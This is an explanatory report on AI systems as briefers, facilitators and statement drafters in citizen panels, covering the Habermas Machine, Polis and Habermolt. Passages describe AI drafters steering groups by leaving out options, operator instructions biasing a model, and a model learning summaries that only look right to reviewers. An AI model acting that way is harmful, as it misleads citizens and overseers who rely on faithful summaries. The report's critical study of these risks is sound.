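# AI systems as briefers and facilitators in citizen deliberation about futures shaped by AI

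## What briefers and facilitators do in a citizen panel

A citizen panel, or mini-public, is a group of ordinary people who learn about a public issue, discuss it with one another and give a considered judgment on it. A lottery usually picks the members, so that the group roughly resembles the population it comes from. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit research institute, lists same-sex marriage, abortion, urban planning and climate change among the subjects that such panels have handled. More than 1,000 have now taken place worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*

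Most panel members arrive knowing little about the issue, so they rely on other people to explain it, run the discussion and write up the group's conclusions. AI systems can now do much of this work, which is appealing because panels are slow and expensive. But whoever does the work can also influence the verdict, and some panels may soon judge plans that an AI system drew up.

### From the lottery to the vote

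A panel on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, in late 2024 followed the usual sequence. The organisers wrote to 12,500 residents and selected 30 delegates who together matched the county's make-up. The delegates spent two weekends learning and deliberating, and produced 23 recommendations with more than 77% approval. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes the panel in its survey of practice, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*.

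The process between the invitation letter and the vote is now fairly standard. In the version that DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* recommends, members receive an information kit before they meet. They then question experts, divide the evidence among small groups and report back to each other. The organisers ask them what evidence is missing and bring in extra speakers to provide it. Small groups weigh the options and draft recommendations, usually through several revisions. The whole panel then votes on each recommendation, which needs 75 to 80% support to enter the final report.

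A panel's work takes at least four full days, often spread over months. Before that, it takes roughly two months to design the process and two more to run the lottery. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* gives budgets from 47,500 US dollars for a small local panel in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France. Much of the money goes to paying members for their time and hiring skilled facilitators.

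The formats differ mainly in what they produce. In a consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology developed in the late 1980s, a dozen or so people question experts in public about a disputed technology and then write a joint report. *The Danish Consensus Conference* explains that this report rests on consensus, not a majority vote. A citizens' assembly is usually larger (France's climate convention had 150 members) and gives an authority a list of recommendations. A deliberative poll produces no joint text. Its organisers survey a random sample, send out balanced briefing materials, bring the sample together for a weekend of moderated small groups and sessions with competing experts, and then ask the original questions again.

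The result is the change in opinion between the two surveys, which can be large. In a South Korean deliberative poll of August 2011, the share who thought that unification with the North would benefit the South rose from 48% to 73%, and support for South Korea having nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the home page of the method that the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, gives these figures. The two surveys can't separate the effects of the other members' arguments, the briefing materials and the person chairing the table.

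### Five roles, and what each can do to the verdict

The planner, which proposes what the panel judges, may be a ministry, a company or an AI system. It influences the panel early, because the panel mostly works with the options the planner laid out. DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* advises against convening a panel when the issue needs only a yes or a no, when the public would merely be a "rubber stamp" for a decision already taken, or when the convening group has its own approach to advocate.

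Planning and convening a panel are separate jobs, though often closely related. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, writes that governance decisions determine a panel's remit, who its experts are and how members arrive at recommendations. Members' control over these matters varies widely. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, contrasts the Danish consensus conference, where citizens write their own questions and pick the presenters from a list, with the German planning cell, which runs many parallel groups of about 25 people and where the commissioning body and conveners fix the topics and presenters beforehand. Hendriks sees a dilemma in that closeness to government, because it gives citizens a direct way to influence policy but also exposes the process to whatever officials need from it.

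The briefer is the person, document or AI system that explains the plan and answers questions about it. A briefer can steer a panel, meaning move its verdict through the choice, order or framing of the information presented, intentionally or not, and even when every statement is true. Unequal speaking time alone can steer a panel. At the French climate convention, a speaker from the ecology ministry had 50 minutes in front of the whole assembly, while a think tank that argues for degrowth (deliberately shrinking economic output) had 5, according to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*.

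In *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, Jens Newig reviews 92 empirical studies and finds that expert input does influence panels' recommendations, through framing, deference to authority and the experts' greater knowledge. The influence is strongest where time is short, where the subject is highly technical, or where nobody can see how the organisers picked the experts. Panels with plenty of time, rival experts and neutral facilitation consistently reinterpreted what they heard and reached their own view. The British participation charity Involve turns much of this into working rules in *Generative learning*. Under its standards, members decide their own questions, and witnesses must understand that they are there to support the discussion and not to direct it.

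A facilitator shares out speaking time, prompts arguments and keeps people on the topic. The OECD's description of the job excludes providing content or directing the outcome. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) tested what happens when facilitators break this rule. They let 107 students in a political science class decide their own course requirements. The students, who did not know they were in a study, talked in groups of about five and then cast a binding vote. The researchers randomly assigned some moderators to stay neutral and others to speak in favour of one option.

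In the neutral groups, 17% of students voted for the less popular writing requirement, a short response paper plus a final paper. Where the moderator favoured it, support was 20.5 percentage points higher. On the exam question, when moderators argued for the unpopular cumulative final exam, support for the alternative fell by about 20 points from 94%. The study covered one class at one university, and the moderators both endorsed an option and gave arguments for it, so the effects of the endorsement and the arguments can't be separated. Still, the students were voting on their own workload, a subject they knew and cared about. Spada and Vreeland also cite a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe in which differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes.

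Leaving the facilitator out isn't neutral either. Some tables at the French convention had none, and the most vocal members took over while others retreated to their phones. But Peter Dienel, who invented the planning cell, distrusted facilitation and thought that group-building "games" mainly gave organisers a chance to manipulate people. His planning cells keep facilitation to a minimum. They put citizens in groups of five, reshuffle the groups for each task, and use up to forty different stewards per project, on the theory that the stewards' biases will cancel out. If the same AI model runs every table, any bias it has is repeated at each one instead of cancelling out.

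The drafter writes the statement or summary of the panel's view, and so decides how much disagreement it records. In a consensus conference the citizens write it themselves. In a planning cell project no citizen has heard all the groups, so the conveners merge the results and nominated members from each cell approve the draft. Hendriks notes that these merged reports tend to have more numbers and fewer qualifications. *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021), which draws on researchers' observation of the French convention, reports that technical and legal experts contributed heavily and that an emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent. DemocracyNext's safeguard is that members always have the final say over the wording.

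Besides voting, the panel can ask for missing evidence, call another witness, send a draft back or reject the plan. Each of these takes time and some confidence, so a panel that is rushed or intimidated may never use these powers.

### Which roles AI systems can fill

Each of the five tasks now has at least one candidate AI system. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* draws on 50 cases from 22 countries, in which the most common uses are making sense of large volumes of comments, answering questions through chatbots, and translating. The OECD found the cases through desk research, so they show which uses exist but not how common those uses are overall. Of the cases, 32 were pilots or one-offs.

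For briefing, the council in Swindon, England, built a tool that rewrites technical government documents in an easy-to-read format. In France, the body that ran a citizens' convention on the end of life adopted a system that answers the public's questions using the convention's videos and records. Many of the chatbots in the OECD's collection only tell people how and when to take part, which is much less likely to steer them than explaining a policy.

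AI facilitation predates the current generation of models. In 2021 the Chilean Senate brought together 514 citizens for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare on a Stanford platform, where an automated facilitator named Alice divided up speaking time and encouraged quiet members to speak. The best-known system for drafting is the Habermas Machine. Google DeepMind built it from language models (AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarise and converse) to produce a group statement, a short text meant to express what the members can jointly endorse.

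AI also does some of the planner's work. The OECD reports that governments already use it to forecast scenarios and to formulate and evaluate policy alternatives. Some companies offer to replace the panel itself with a synthetic population, a set of simulated citizens whose opinions a client can query. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns governments not to treat simulations as a substitute for involving real people. DemocracyNext objects more bluntly that a synthetic population does not learn or listen to anyone.

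People disagree about how far to use AI in the middle three roles. The OECD treats AI facilitation as a promising way to hold more discussions. DemocracyNext thinks members lose almost nothing when AI transcribes and translates, and that a first-pass summary is sometimes worth what they lose by it. But it argues that handing over facilitation, or the work of making sense of the discussion, removes the activity that makes the exercise deliberation. Whether that is right depends partly on what a panel is for. The loss matters less if the aim is only a sound recommendation than if it is to help citizens get better at deliberating.

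### Fishkin's trilemma

The main argument for using AI starts from what Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. He wants a democratic process to have political equality, so that everyone's view counts the same; mass participation, so that most people take part; and deliberation, so that they think the matter through. He claims that familiar institutions can deliver any two of these only by giving up the third.

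In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) compare how well three methods provide equality, participation and deliberation. Large-scale voting provides equality and participation, but voters needn't have thought about the issue. Online forums let great numbers of people argue, but organised or well-placed groups can dominate them. A deliberative poll gives a fair sample of people the conditions to think, but leaves everyone else out. Such polls are hard to enlarge partly because they need so many facilitators. The usual advice is to split a panel into groups of six to eight, so a discussion among a million people would need at least 125,000 facilitators. Software that could facilitate these groups would remove that limit, and the Habermas Machine writes its statements in seconds, where human mediators took minutes.

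This argument is decent, but it covers less than its advocates sometimes suggest. It applies best to facilitators and drafters, whose labour grows with the number of groups. A briefing document already costs almost nothing to copy, so the benefit of an AI briefer is that it can answer each member's own questions. Cheaper facilitation also does not reduce the number of days citizens have to give up, and people with days to spare are not a representative sample of the public. The OECD adds that no digital tool can fix the weak link between what panels recommend and what governments do.

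### A plan for hospitals that nobody has seen

In a hypothetical case, a region convenes 100 residents, chosen by lottery, to judge a 15-year plan for its hospitals. An AI system drafted the plan, under which AI would come to run the hospitals largely by itself, making most diagnoses, deciding who is treated first, and scheduling beds, staff and operations. Human clinicians would keep a smaller role. The panel can accept the plan, reject it or ask for changes.

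Nobody, including the 100 panel members, has been a patient in such a hospital. Panels normally draw much of their good sense from members' experience. Here, members know from experience of today's hospitals what they care about, such as waiting times or having a person to complain to, but not how the new arrangement would turn out. Panels can still deal with unfamiliar technology. In 1999 fourteen Australians, among them a stockbroker and a tarot reader, considered the use of gene technology in food. The science was difficult and incomplete and the witnesses were sharply partisan, but the panel wrote a report that surprised politicians and the citizens themselves. However, gene technology had outside specialists who could argue with each other in front of the panel, and there may be none for a plan that a machine wrote last month.

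The residents' decision also can't be checked against a correct answer, because the outcome is 15 years away and the decision depends partly on values. A quiz can only test whether they know what the plan contains, so it wouldn't reveal whether a briefer had steered them into accepting it.

The hardest problem is that the best-informed explainer may be the system that made the plan, or the company that sells it. It has access to the assumptions, the rejected alternatives and the figures behind each stage, and can answer a question about year nine on the spot. It also has the most obvious reason to present the plan well. This matters even if an AI system has no motives of its own, because its developer may earn money if the panel approves the plan, and a system that ranked one plan first while drafting may explain it in the same terms that led to that ranking. Ministries and contractors have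 always had this conflict of interest when presenting their own proposals, but people tend to discount a salesman's claims. Many people assume AI output is neutral, as the OECD warns, and accept it with less scrutiny.

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the planner explain the plan. That person still has to learn it first, and the quickest way is to ask the system that wrote it.

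## The Habermas Machine: drafting a statement a small group can endorse

The Habermas Machine only drafts statements, for groups of up to five people. Its developers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their summary, proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

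These results are dated, because DeepMind ran the experiments in 2023 on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and current models write much better. But later systems still use the same basic design, in which software writes several drafts and a vote picks one.

### From private opinions to a group statement

Each group spends about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members first have five minutes to write an opinion in private. The opinions average 65 words and usually include a reason. Members never talk to each other. The researchers call this caucus mediation, after mediators who meet each party alone before proposing a deal.

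The system then produces a statement in three steps:

1. A generative model reads the question and all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
2. A personal reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16.
3. A counting rule turns the predicted rankings into one winner.

The reward model takes the question, one member's opinion and one candidate statement, and outputs a score predicting how much that member would like the statement. DeepMind trained it on rankings by earlier participants, split into pairs of a preferred and a less preferred statement. It used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that someone prefers one statement to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are a and b, the chance of preferring the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of one gives 73%. For five members and 16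 candidates, the model produces 80 scores, and the system sorts each member's 16 scores into a predicted ballot.

The system repeats this simulated election to get several finalists, which the real members then rank. Members see four, according to *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer based on the study's supplementary material. If each repetition starts from 16 new drafts, the reward model has eliminated 60 drafts before the members vote.

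Each member reads the top-ranked statement and writes a private critique of it. The generative model then uses the critiques, the original opinions and the top-ranked statement to write revised candidates. The reward model screens these too, and the members rank the finalists. Finally, the members choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system and found that the simulated election contributed most to members' endorsement, more than the generative model's extra training. The reward model has only 1.4 billion parameters, compared with the generative model's 70 billion, but it predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger Google model from 2024 that was given only instructions. The researchers attribute this to the reward model's training on real rankings.

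The follow-up warns, though, that language models can be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and that a member who struggles to put a view into words may get a less accurate ballot. Members can't see the ballots the model fills in for them. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members these ballots so they can correct them.

### Counting the ballots

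Both the simulated and the real elections use a counting rule called the Schulze method. Suppose five members of the hospital panel use the system and rank three statements. Statement A approves the plan as it stands. Statement B lets AI schedule beds and staff but leaves clinicians to decide whom to treat first. Statement C rejects the plan.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
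|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

A and C have two first choices each, and B has one. Many ranked-choice elections would eliminate B and pass its vote to A, which would then win 3 to 2. The Schulze method instead compares the statements two at a time. B beats A 3 to 2, because the two members who favour C and the one who favours B all prefer B to A. B also beats C 3 to 2, because the two members who favour A prefer B to C. So B wins despite having the fewest first choices, and it is the only statement that nobody ranks last.

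Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then considers chains of wins as well as direct wins, and a chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. A statement wins overall if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

The researchers chose the Schulze method partly because a language model that answers the same prompt 16 times will often write nearly the same thing. Suppose it writes three near-copies of A and one C, and three of the five members prefer A to C. If only first choices counted, those three could split their votes among the copies, and C would win with two votes. In the Schulze count, every copy of A beats C by 3 to 2, so one of the copies wins, just as a single A would have. Near-identical candidates therefore can't split the vote, a property called independence of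 clones.

Rankings also make exaggeration less useful. The system's 2022 predecessor combined members' predicted approval scores, treating one person's strong agreement as comparable with another's, so someone could gain by overstating a preference. Group members using the 2024 system can still misstate their opinions to influence the drafts, and Tessler and colleagues say in the follow-up that nobody knows how well that would work.

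### The power of whoever writes the candidates

Now suppose the generative model never writes B. The five members' views are unchanged, and nobody tampers with a ballot or tells them anything false. But they can only choose between A and C, and A wins 3 to 2. The panel approves the plan as it stands, although three of its five members would have preferred that clinicians still decide whom to treat first.

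The Schulze method can't help here, because it deals with surplus copies but can't add missing options. The 2024 system had no special mechanism for producing varied candidates. As Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up, it only made sure that no text appeared twice. They would like the set of candidates to reflect the spread of opinion in the group, with some leaning towards each side.

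A drafter can also add options. In one session on whether voting should be compulsory, the winning first-round statement proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout. According to the explainer *Habermas Machine*, none of the five participants had suggested this. Inventing a compromise is one of the more useful things a mediator can do, but it means a group may endorse a statement containing a policy that the software introduced.

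Members have some protection because the generative model takes their opinions and critiques as input. Anyone who wants clinicians to keep control of treatment decisions can write that down, and a decent model will probably turn it into a candidate statement. But this works only for options that members can think of. Few residents would know which parts of a 15-year hospital plan can be separated from the rest, and the planner, who does know, may not want to split it up.

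Choosing the questions gives the same kind of power at an earlier stage. DeepMind's researchers wrote 175 example questions, had a language model generate 10,000 more, and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. The political theorist Palomo Hernández notes in his critique, *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), that the examples cover horoscopes but not the regulation of big technology companies. One is about increasing corporate taxes "further", which may suggest that they have already gone up a lot. He accepts that the choice of questions isn't strictly part of the machine and that a panel could bring its own.

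Two later projects change how the candidate statements are generated. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats writing a statement as a series of choices about which piece of a word comes next, and uses a language model to estimate how each member would value those choices. One version looks for the statement that is best for the least satisfied member. In the hospital example, that would favour B, which is nobody's last choice. It should also make B more likely to be written, since the search for a broadly acceptable text happens during the writing and not afterwards.

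The other project lets users' AI agents write candidate statements. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an agent that interviews them and then deliberates on their behalf. If an agent finds that an important position is missing, it can write a statement to add to the pool. All the agents then rank the whole pool, and a Schulze count determines the winner. Michiel Bakker, one of the two lead authors of the 2024 study, is a co-author of the paper.

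Low and colleagues worried that agents that both write and vote would write to win. They compared the site's method with nine others on ten deliberations. Two language models judged whether each agent's profile fitted the resulting statement better than a baseline statement that a single model had written directly from the opinions. The site's statements won 62% of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93% from the other. When a central model wrote 15 deliberately varied candidates and the agents only ranked them, the figures fell to 24% and 36%. This is weak evidence for letting the agents that vote also write, because the site's candidates had built up over weeks while the central model wrote its list in one go, and because no human judged any of the statements.

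### The contest with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, DeepMind recruited 75 groups of six and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay when the group preferred what they wrote. For each question, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

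This is a real but modest advantage over amateur mediators. They had training but weren't professionals, so the explainer is wrong to call them untrained. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, and members tended to like longer statements, but the gap in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

A group of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. There was no significant difference in their ratings of whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority. For a citizen panel, those two qualities probably matter more than clarity. The article's summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's strengths, but that claim seems to rest on a different rating, in which the machine's statements sounded less like the writer's own opinion.

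The contest also left out the critique phase, which is half of the machine's procedure. Critiques helped the machine in three other sets of groups, where members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might like whatever they have just put work into, so the researchers ran a further experiment to test this. All 245 participants wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that hadn't been given them. Members still ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher. A human mediator would presumably benefit from reading critiques too, so either the mediator or the machine could have won a contest with the full procedure.

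People may also trust a statement more because software wrote it. In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that trust in the machine may come from misunderstanding how much its designers decided, such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the research group MINT, they called for more research on how such perceptions shape outcomes. A straightforward test would be to show people identical statements, labelled as written by either a person or software.

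No independent team appears to have rerun these experiments with human groups, so the 56% figure still comes from one team using one old model. That team emphasizes speed, fairness and the prospect of working with much larger groups more than beating human mediators.

### How far opinions moved

DeepMind asked participants for their position on each question before and after the sessions. It measured group agreement as the share of members on one side minus the share on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points and an even split scores zero. In the three main sets of groups, agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

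To test whether members moved closer together simply because they learned what others thought, the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate each other's opinions without any group statement. Agreement did not change. These people also skipped the critique phase, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the group statement. But the critiques are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the contest with human mediators had no critique phase either, and in the rounds that the human won, opinions converged about as much as they did with the machine. A reasonable statement of common ground seems to bring people together, whether a person or the machine writes it.

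Participants said their view had stayed the same in 60% of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30%. Yet in two thirds of rounds they picked the final group statement over their own original opinion as the better expression of what they now thought. The machine may therefore have succeeded partly by expressing people's views better than they had in five minutes of typing.

The researchers also measured how much the statements reflected the minority's views in each group. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They embedded a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to each question and drew a line between the two. Any other text's place along that line was its estimated position on the question. They could then treat a group statement's position as a weighted average of the majority's and the minority's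 positions.

Minorities made up 29% of members on average and had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after critiques, probably because minorities object to a first statement that suits the majority and the revision accommodates some of their objections. The members themselves, however, tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

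The final experiment came closest to a real citizen panel. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that runs lotteries for citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for five positions rose:

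| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, though this could be due to chance.

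DeepMind called this a virtual citizens' assembly, but participants did no fact-finding and heard no expert testimony, which is how members of an assembly learn about an issue. The machine does not check facts either, and the researchers warn that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. People start with some knowledge of prisons or the minimum wage, but five residents discussing the hospital plan could all endorse a statement based on the same misunderstanding of what the AI would be allowed to do.

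### What the bias test could detect

When separate groups all move the same way, either deliberation is drawing people towards a shared view or the software is pushing them. The shifts towards more lenient prison and asylum policies, a higher minimum wage and net zero make the second explanation worth taking seriously, because the British left tends to favour all of these and researchers have documented political leanings in language models. But the shift on national pride and the possible move against free childcare don't fit that pattern.

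The researchers used the same line between "yes" and "no" to test for bias. For each group and question, they calculated the fraction of the machine's statements that fell on the "yes" side of the group's median opinion. If the machine had pushed people's opinions, groups that saw more statements leaning towards "yes" should have moved further towards "yes". The relationship was not statistically significant. A similar test found no link between statements that leaned towards the majority and movement towards the majority.

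This test is sensible and better than asking participants whether the machine seemed neutral. But a non-significant result doesn't show that there was no effect. The estimate was positive, at 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.25. A moderate effect would fit the data as well as no effect would.

The measure is also crude. A text's position on the line correlated at 0.64 with its writer's own rating, so it captured about 41% of the variation in those ratings. The measure also records only which side a statement leans to. A statement can sit exactly at the group's median and still influence people through the reasons it includes or omits, or through a compromise that nobody had asked for. Two hospital statements that both give the plan cautious approval could score the same, even if one mentions shorter waiting times and the other mentions the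 loss of a doctor to complain to.

The test could also miss a lean that was constant across groups, because it compares groups with one another and the same model wrote for all of them. Such a lean would produce little difference between groups, even though it could move them all in the same direction.

Bias can also come from an operator's instructions to a model. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined claims that Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote as context for others to read, and found a lean towards the anti-abortion side. The researchers removed the guidelines in the model's instructions one at a time, and without one of them the lean was no longer statistically significant. A single line of instructions could also bias a system that drafts group statements, so a clean result from 2023 gives a panel little evidence about a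 version with a newer model or different instructions. Someone would have to repeat the test whenever either changed.

### Whether endorsement is the right target

DeepMind trained the Habermas Machine to write statements that people will endorse. Several critics think this is the wrong goal for deliberation.

Palomo Hernández, who makes the fullest case against the machine, argues that its designers misread Habermas. Habermas thought people must be open to agreement when they enter a discussion, but he didn't require them to reach it, and even called consensus "unattainable". People in a real discussion may discover that their positions are irreconcilable, but that outcome counts as a failure for a machine that has to output an agreement. Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, when the purpose of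 deliberating is to work out what those preferences should be. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from the scholar Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay in the computing magazine CACM, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra adds that the study never measured whether participants came to respect or understand those they disagreed with. The machine might have produced wording that everyone could accept without reducing their disagreement. Much of the essay concerns the loss of direct talk between people.

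Tessler and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They argue that a group statement can describe the range of opinions in the group instead of expressing a single view. People may endorse it as the result of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement", without sharing every part of it. Their 2026 follow-up defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which could take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". It describes the statements as proposals for further discussion, which people can reject.

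The reply answers part of the objection. Palomo Hernández overstates his case in saying the design rules out ending in disagreement, because the machine could write an accurate account of a deadlock and would return it if members ranked it highest. His point about preferences also needs qualifying, since a fair number of participants changed their minds. But the training doesn't reward the machine for describing a disagreement clearly rather than hiding it in a vague sentence. The reward model predicts which statements people will rank highly, and people may well prefer the vague one. Everyone on the hospital panel could endorse a statement in favour of safe, prompt and humane care without helping the region decide whether to adopt the plan.

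DeepMind's small groups mostly avoided this problem, as outside raters found their statements informative. The follow-up paper acknowledges that larger groups might get short, bland ones. In Low and colleagues' comparison of ten methods, the most representative statements tended to be generic. Two AI judges rated how usable each statement was for a policymaker, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). They gave the website's usual method 2.2 and 1.5, and a single model instructed to be specific 3.9 and 2.9.

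Low and colleagues conclude that agents did not recognise the specific statements as their own, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. With one AI model as judge, the specific statements beat the baseline for only 26% of agents. With the other, they did so for 87%, close to the 93% for the usual method. So asking for specifics may reduce endorsement a lot or only a little, depending on the judge.

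An AI system can instead be used to improve the quality of the discussion. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, ran an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before the groups met, some participants talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own thinking without pushing them towards a view. Their discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a standard index of deliberative quality than those of people who had not reflected beforehand, or who had reflected alone. The gain was largest in groups that disagreed. Chatbot users also reported more empathy towards people with opposing views, one of the outcomes that Sætra found missing from the 2024 study.

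### When agents do the voting

The Habermas Machine predicts how group members would vote, but the members then vote themselves, so they can correct at least some of its mistakes. Habermolt usually omits this check. An agent can join a deliberation, write an opinion and rank the statements without its user knowing the deliberation exists. Users can revise anything their agent has done, but of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one.

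The agents' opinions also resembled one another more than their users' probably did. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Low and colleagues suspect that when agents lacked information about their users, they fell back on the model's own view of the topic.

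Simulated people also agree with each other too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a well-known logic puzzle and replayed each discussion with AI agents, giving each agent the initial answer of the participant it replaced. The rate of full consensus among the humans depended on how Shao counted people who never posted, but when the comparison was limited to groups with similar participation, the agents still reached full consensus more often, by 34 percentage points for ordinary chat models and 44 for models that reason before answering. Whether the agents agreed did not indicate whether they had found the right answer.

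## Summarising thousands of opinions: who is represented and who is lost

Five people can read a group statement and say whether it represents them. A consultation with thousands of participants needs another way to turn their views into something an official can read, and the result is harder to check. In one method, participants vote on each other's short statements, and software groups the participants by how they voted. In the other, participants write freely and a language model summarises their responses.

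### Voting on short statements

Polis, an open-source web tool from 2012, is the usual example of the voting method. Participants see one statement at a time, of up to 140 characters, and choose to agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software groups participants by their votes. It builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 for a pass. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone with fewer than seven votes. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who voted alike appear close together, and divides the participants into two to five groups.

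To find common ground, Polis estimates what share of each group agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. Suppose 1,000 residents comment on the hospital plan and fall into a group of 900 and a group of 100. A statement with 90% support in the large group and 10% in the small one has 82% support overall but scores 0.09. A statement with 65% support in each group scores 0.42 and ranks higher. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) links this to "bridging-based ranking", a general name for favouring what diverse groups all approve of.

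In 2015 Taiwan used Polis to consult the public on regulating Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, of whom 1,238 voted often enough to be included in the analysis. They split into a group for Uber and a group against. The two groups disagreed about whether taxi drivers had bad manners, but both thought taxi services could improve and drivers should have liability insurance. A conventional poll with fixed questions might well have missed this agreement.

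At the time, Polis used no language model, so it couldn't invent an opinion. Every statement in its results was in somebody's own words, with a count of the votes. But it can still leave people out. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations containing about 6.5 million votes. The typical conversation had 128 statements but only about 32 votes per participant, so it matters a lot which statements people see.

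Polis randomly picks which statements to show each participant, with odds that depend on earlier votes. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to be picked as one that everyone disagreed with, other things being equal. This helps to find consensus, but an unpopular view reaches fewer of the people who might have shared it. (A software error gave all statements equal odds between March 2025 and July 2026.) The organisers also influence what participants see. They typically write 23 statements before voting opens, and in about half of the conversations a moderator had to approve a participant's statement before anyone else saw it. Polis doesn't tell participants whether their statements were approved.

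Even the number of groups Polis reports can depend on the order in which votes came in, because each time it regroups people, it starts from the previous grouping. It reported just two groups in three quarters of the conversations. When Gelauff regrouped people using only the final votes, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. Gelauff doesn't claim the new numbers are more correct, but the grouping matters because the consensus score protects a minority only if the software puts it in a group of its own. If rural patients end up inside a larger group, their objections barely affect the score.

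### A thousand people at a hundred tables

Votes on short statements also reveal little about people's reasons, which a summary of free text can include. Summarising free text was harder in 2023, when *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* reported that limits on how much text a model could take in significantly affected the quality of its results. These limits are mostly no longer a problem. Tessler and colleagues estimate that the largest grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.

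Checking the summary is the harder problem. Opinions in DeepMind's experiment averaged 65 words, so 1,000 of them would come to 65,000 words, the length of a novel. Nobody can easily tell whether a one-page summary of that much text has dropped a view, exaggerated one, or added one that no participant gave. Tessler and colleagues treat this as a case of scalable oversight, the AI safety problem of how people can supervise work that is too large or difficult for them to check. Training can make the problem worse, because a model may learn to produce summaries that merely look right if reviewers reward them.

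They propose working in layers:

1. Divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, and have a system like the Habermas Machine find a statement for each table.
2. Put the tables into ten clusters of ten, and look for agreement among the ten table statements in each cluster.
3. Do the same with the ten cluster statements to get one statement for everybody.

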